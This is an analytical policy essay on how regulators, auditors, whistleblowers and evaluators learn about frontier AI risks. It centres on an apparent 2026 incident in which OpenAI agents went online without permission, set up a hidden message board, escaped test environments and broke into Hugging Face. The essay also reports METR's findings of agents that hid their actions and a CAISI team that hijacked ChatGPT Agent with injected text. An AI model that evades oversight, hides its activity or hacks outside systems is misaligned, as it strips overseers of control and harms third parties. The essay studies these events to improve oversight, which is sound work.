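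Such deadlines help only after the developer has discovered the incident. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline starting that day would have expired on 23 July and a 15-day deadline on 4 August, but OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

An earlier report might have made a difference. On about 26 May, OpenAI's staff saw agents using the internet without permission. If that had counted as a critical incident under SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days, by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. But the law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Agents that go online without permission and hurt nobody might fit neither category. Aviation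 authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes, and a similar rule for AI would have covered the events of May.

According to Pao and colleagues, Connecticut's SB 5 requires large frontier developers to send their own officers and directors a quarterly summary of anonymised internal reports about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's incident leaders did not know in early July that agents were exchanging messages. They needed similar reports, but much faster. A quarterly summary can leave a warning unread for three months, and it includes a fact only if an employee has recognised it as a catastrophic risk and reported it.

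Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. To check compliance, the European Commission can demand documents and information without waiting for a report. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

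A legal right to information does not guarantee a useful answer. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint, which says OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested this claim. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An authority also has to know what to ask for, and before July few officials would have thought to ask whether a developer's agents had set up a message board.

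### Employees who speak up

Employees can tell a regulator things it has not thought to ask about, including things that no document records. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even when no law has been broken. This partly addresses the complaint in the Right to Warn letter that ordinary whistleblower protections cover only illegal conduct. SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

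The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly cover a conversation with a private evaluator. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

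Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and if so, the dismissals could silence people whatever the reason for them. A regulator would have trouble noticing, because a lack of complaints could mean either that employees are afraid or that nothing is wrong.

### Making the developer prove its case

In a safety case, a company sets out step by step why it believes a system is safe enough for a particular use, and gives its evidence. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries already write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer prepare one before a major decision such as a release. An independent reviewer would check it and pass it to the decision-maker, which could be the company's board or a regulator. The reviewer would assume the system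 is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

Buhl and colleagues sketch what a safety case might contain. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event. The evidence includes test results, experts' views on which abilities would be dangerous, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The case holds only under certain conditions, for example that people use the model only through the developer's own service, with monitoring. The developer has to write a new case once the model improves beyond a set margin.

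Nobody could confirm such an objective from experience, because ruling out a yearly risk above one in ten million with the usual 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without a disaster. The case therefore depends on the argument and the tests, and METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates how weak the tests can be.

A regulator could instead write detailed rules, but it would first have to know which precautions work. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers have more information about this and get it earlier. Some of that knowledge is tacit, so developers may find it hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. Buhl and colleagues therefore consider it more efficient to make developers find adequate precautions and justify them. The regulator then only has to judge the result, which it can do even if it could not have found the precautions itself.

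Tacit knowledge can still cause trouble, in different ways for good and bad news. If an engineer is sure that a safeguard works but cannot explain why, she will not convince the reviewer, so the developer has to run another test or delay the release. But she may leave a concern out of the document if she cannot explain it. The testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off had no measurement to put into a safety case. Reviewers should therefore interview such people as well as read what the company submits.

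Writing a safety case could also bring scattered facts together. Someone who had to argue that a model could not guide a novice through an experiment would have good reason to consult both teams in the earlier example, the one that tested the model's laboratory skills and the one adding live video.

Critics say safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this and add that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Because each review depends on judgement, reviewers could also favour the company. Reviews take a lot of expert time too, but this matters less when only a handful of developers have to submit safety cases.

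### Government testers

A government can also produce some of the knowledge itself. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with two government bodies, America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI's staff discovered two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The staff first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless. But when they combined the flaws with text that hijacked the AI, about half of their attempts to take over the user's session succeeded. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

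AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and in GPT-5 before its release. TMCnet reports that OpenAI gave AISI unreleased versions of the models with some restrictions removed, internal policy documents, and monitoring models whose written reasoning the testers could read. The two teams met weekly, and AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded with changes, from stricter enforcement of its policies to retraining.

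Work of this kind weakens the claim that only developers can have the relevant knowledge. AISI's staff learn to get around a model's safeguards by practice, as Polanyi's medical student learns to diagnose. They keep that skill when the next model arrives. A public institute can also test rival companies' models, and it can ask intelligence agencies who is trying to misuse the models more easily than a developer can. A regulator could hire or borrow people with these skills.

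These accounts come from OpenAI or repeat its announcement, and OpenAI had little reason to publicise tests that went badly. The access was also voluntary, so a developer that expected an embarrassing result could offer less next time, and the institute might not know what it had missed. Testing a product's safeguards before launch would also not reveal how carefully the company runs its own experiments, which is where the failure in July occurred.

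### Outside auditors and investigators

METR examined companies' internal conduct more directly for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how they used those models. METR assessed the companies as well as particular models, and it plans to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for a release. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the report, but METR (2026) wrote that they had no editorial control.

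METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and some tried to hide what they had done.

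METR published this on 19 May 2026, after sending each company a private report. So when OpenAI resumed its cyber tests in July, it had already received a general warning from outside and specific ones from its own staff. A company can learn about a risk from an audit, but someone with authority still has to act on it.

After the attack, OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to investigate. They planned to spend two days at the company, from 29 to 31 July, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July, when nearly all the transcripts were from. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

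During the first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third, they received 1,196, selected by searching for agents that had used the message board. Had they stopped after the second visit, they would have missed most of the agents and known about the rest only through OpenAI's first selection. They also spoke at some length with nine of OpenAI's researchers.

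OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the work. The private version had over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. Wijk and colleagues said that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions. But they also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and said this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their main conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

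Wijk and colleagues faced another problem that better terms would not have solved. The AI agents that did much of their reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

METR had asked for more in a proposal of 28 July, which called on companies to keep a record of all such incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst. The Decoder reports that the researchers would run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data to find out which had caused the behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

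A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted the law to require such investigations after any sufficiently severe incident. The proposed model was the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes without needing an invitation from the airline. That model suits disasters that people notice, but someone would have had to report the quieter events of May and June before an investigator could examine them.

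Giving outsiders access creates risks. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and systematically probed its public systems in May. It called these near misses and spent more on security. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had gone beyond the limits of the tests at two outside testing partners. Each new organisation that holds a lab's secrets or runs its models without safeguards is another possible source of a leak or an escape. That is a reason to rely on a few well-protected testers for the most sensitive work.

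### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for longer than a visiting investigator would and has access to non-public material. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators the right to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them the kind of access an employee has. Later that month, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

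The companies narrowed their promises once they began to negotiate. Two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports. The labs also feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, so one idea under discussion was to bar them from working at two labs at once. This would protect the secrets but make it harder to compare the labs.

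On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms in the table come mainly from thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it may speak to |
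| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's outside evaluators work under restrictions that few employees face. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards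 for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In October, METR had proposed something closer to Altman's promise, saying that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

Apollo's rule on conversations is the most troubling of these limits. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose the engineer who tested a filter for two days, and only in English, tells Apollo about it over lunch. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and no record exists, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also prevents Apollo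 from publishing the kind of knowledge that outsiders can get only by being on site.

The agreements are still useful because OpenAI will give evaluators training data, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models, which no outsider could otherwise examine. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But as thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An evaluator who knew everything about one training run could still have missed the decision to restart the tests in July.

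Anthropic has chosen Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. It also mentions an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by refusing payment, but it still relies on the labs for access. A public fund financed by a levy on developers could support evaluators without letting any developer choose its own.

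### Warnings to possible victims

Regulators and evaluators cannot repair a hospital's servers, so some knowledge has to go to the people on the spot, which is Hayek's second route. The hospital's technician needs to know which program is unsafe, what to do about it and how soon. She can act without knowing the cause, just as the cannery can buy less tin without knowing why it is scarce.

Computer security already has a routine for this. Whoever finds a flaw in a program tells its maker, as OpenAI did when it found the flaw in JFrog's software, and the maker can write a fix and send it to every customer. The finder does not need to know who the customers are. The routine helps less with stolen passwords, because somebody has to find their owners one by one, and it does not help with a pathogen.

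Attackers can also learn from a warning where to look. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals run a faulty program, that 100 of them install the fix each day, and that attackers need three days after a public announcement to build a working attack. If the hospitals learn of the fault from that announcement, 700 are still unprotected when the attacks begin. If they learn of it privately a week earlier, all 1,000 can install the fix before the attacks begin. But one careless recipient could leak the warning and remove that advantage.

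Incident-reporting laws currently do little for these hospitals. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing annual reports in 2027, with incident data anonymised and combined. These may help legislators see patterns, but they will arrive too late and with too little detail to help a technician. The office would do more good by passing urgent warnings straight to the organisations at risk.

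Victims of attacks also have knowledge that developers need, as Hugging Face did in July. If every frontier developer had to staff a desk to receive clues from companies under attack at any hour, OpenAI might have learned what was happening some days earlier. That would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have stopped its tests before the 19 July alert about agents attacking its own systems.

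Someone who receives a prompt and accurate warning still has to decide how to respond. For example, a hospital technician may know that the scanners cannot take an update until their manufacturer approves it, and disconnect them from the pharmacy's network instead.
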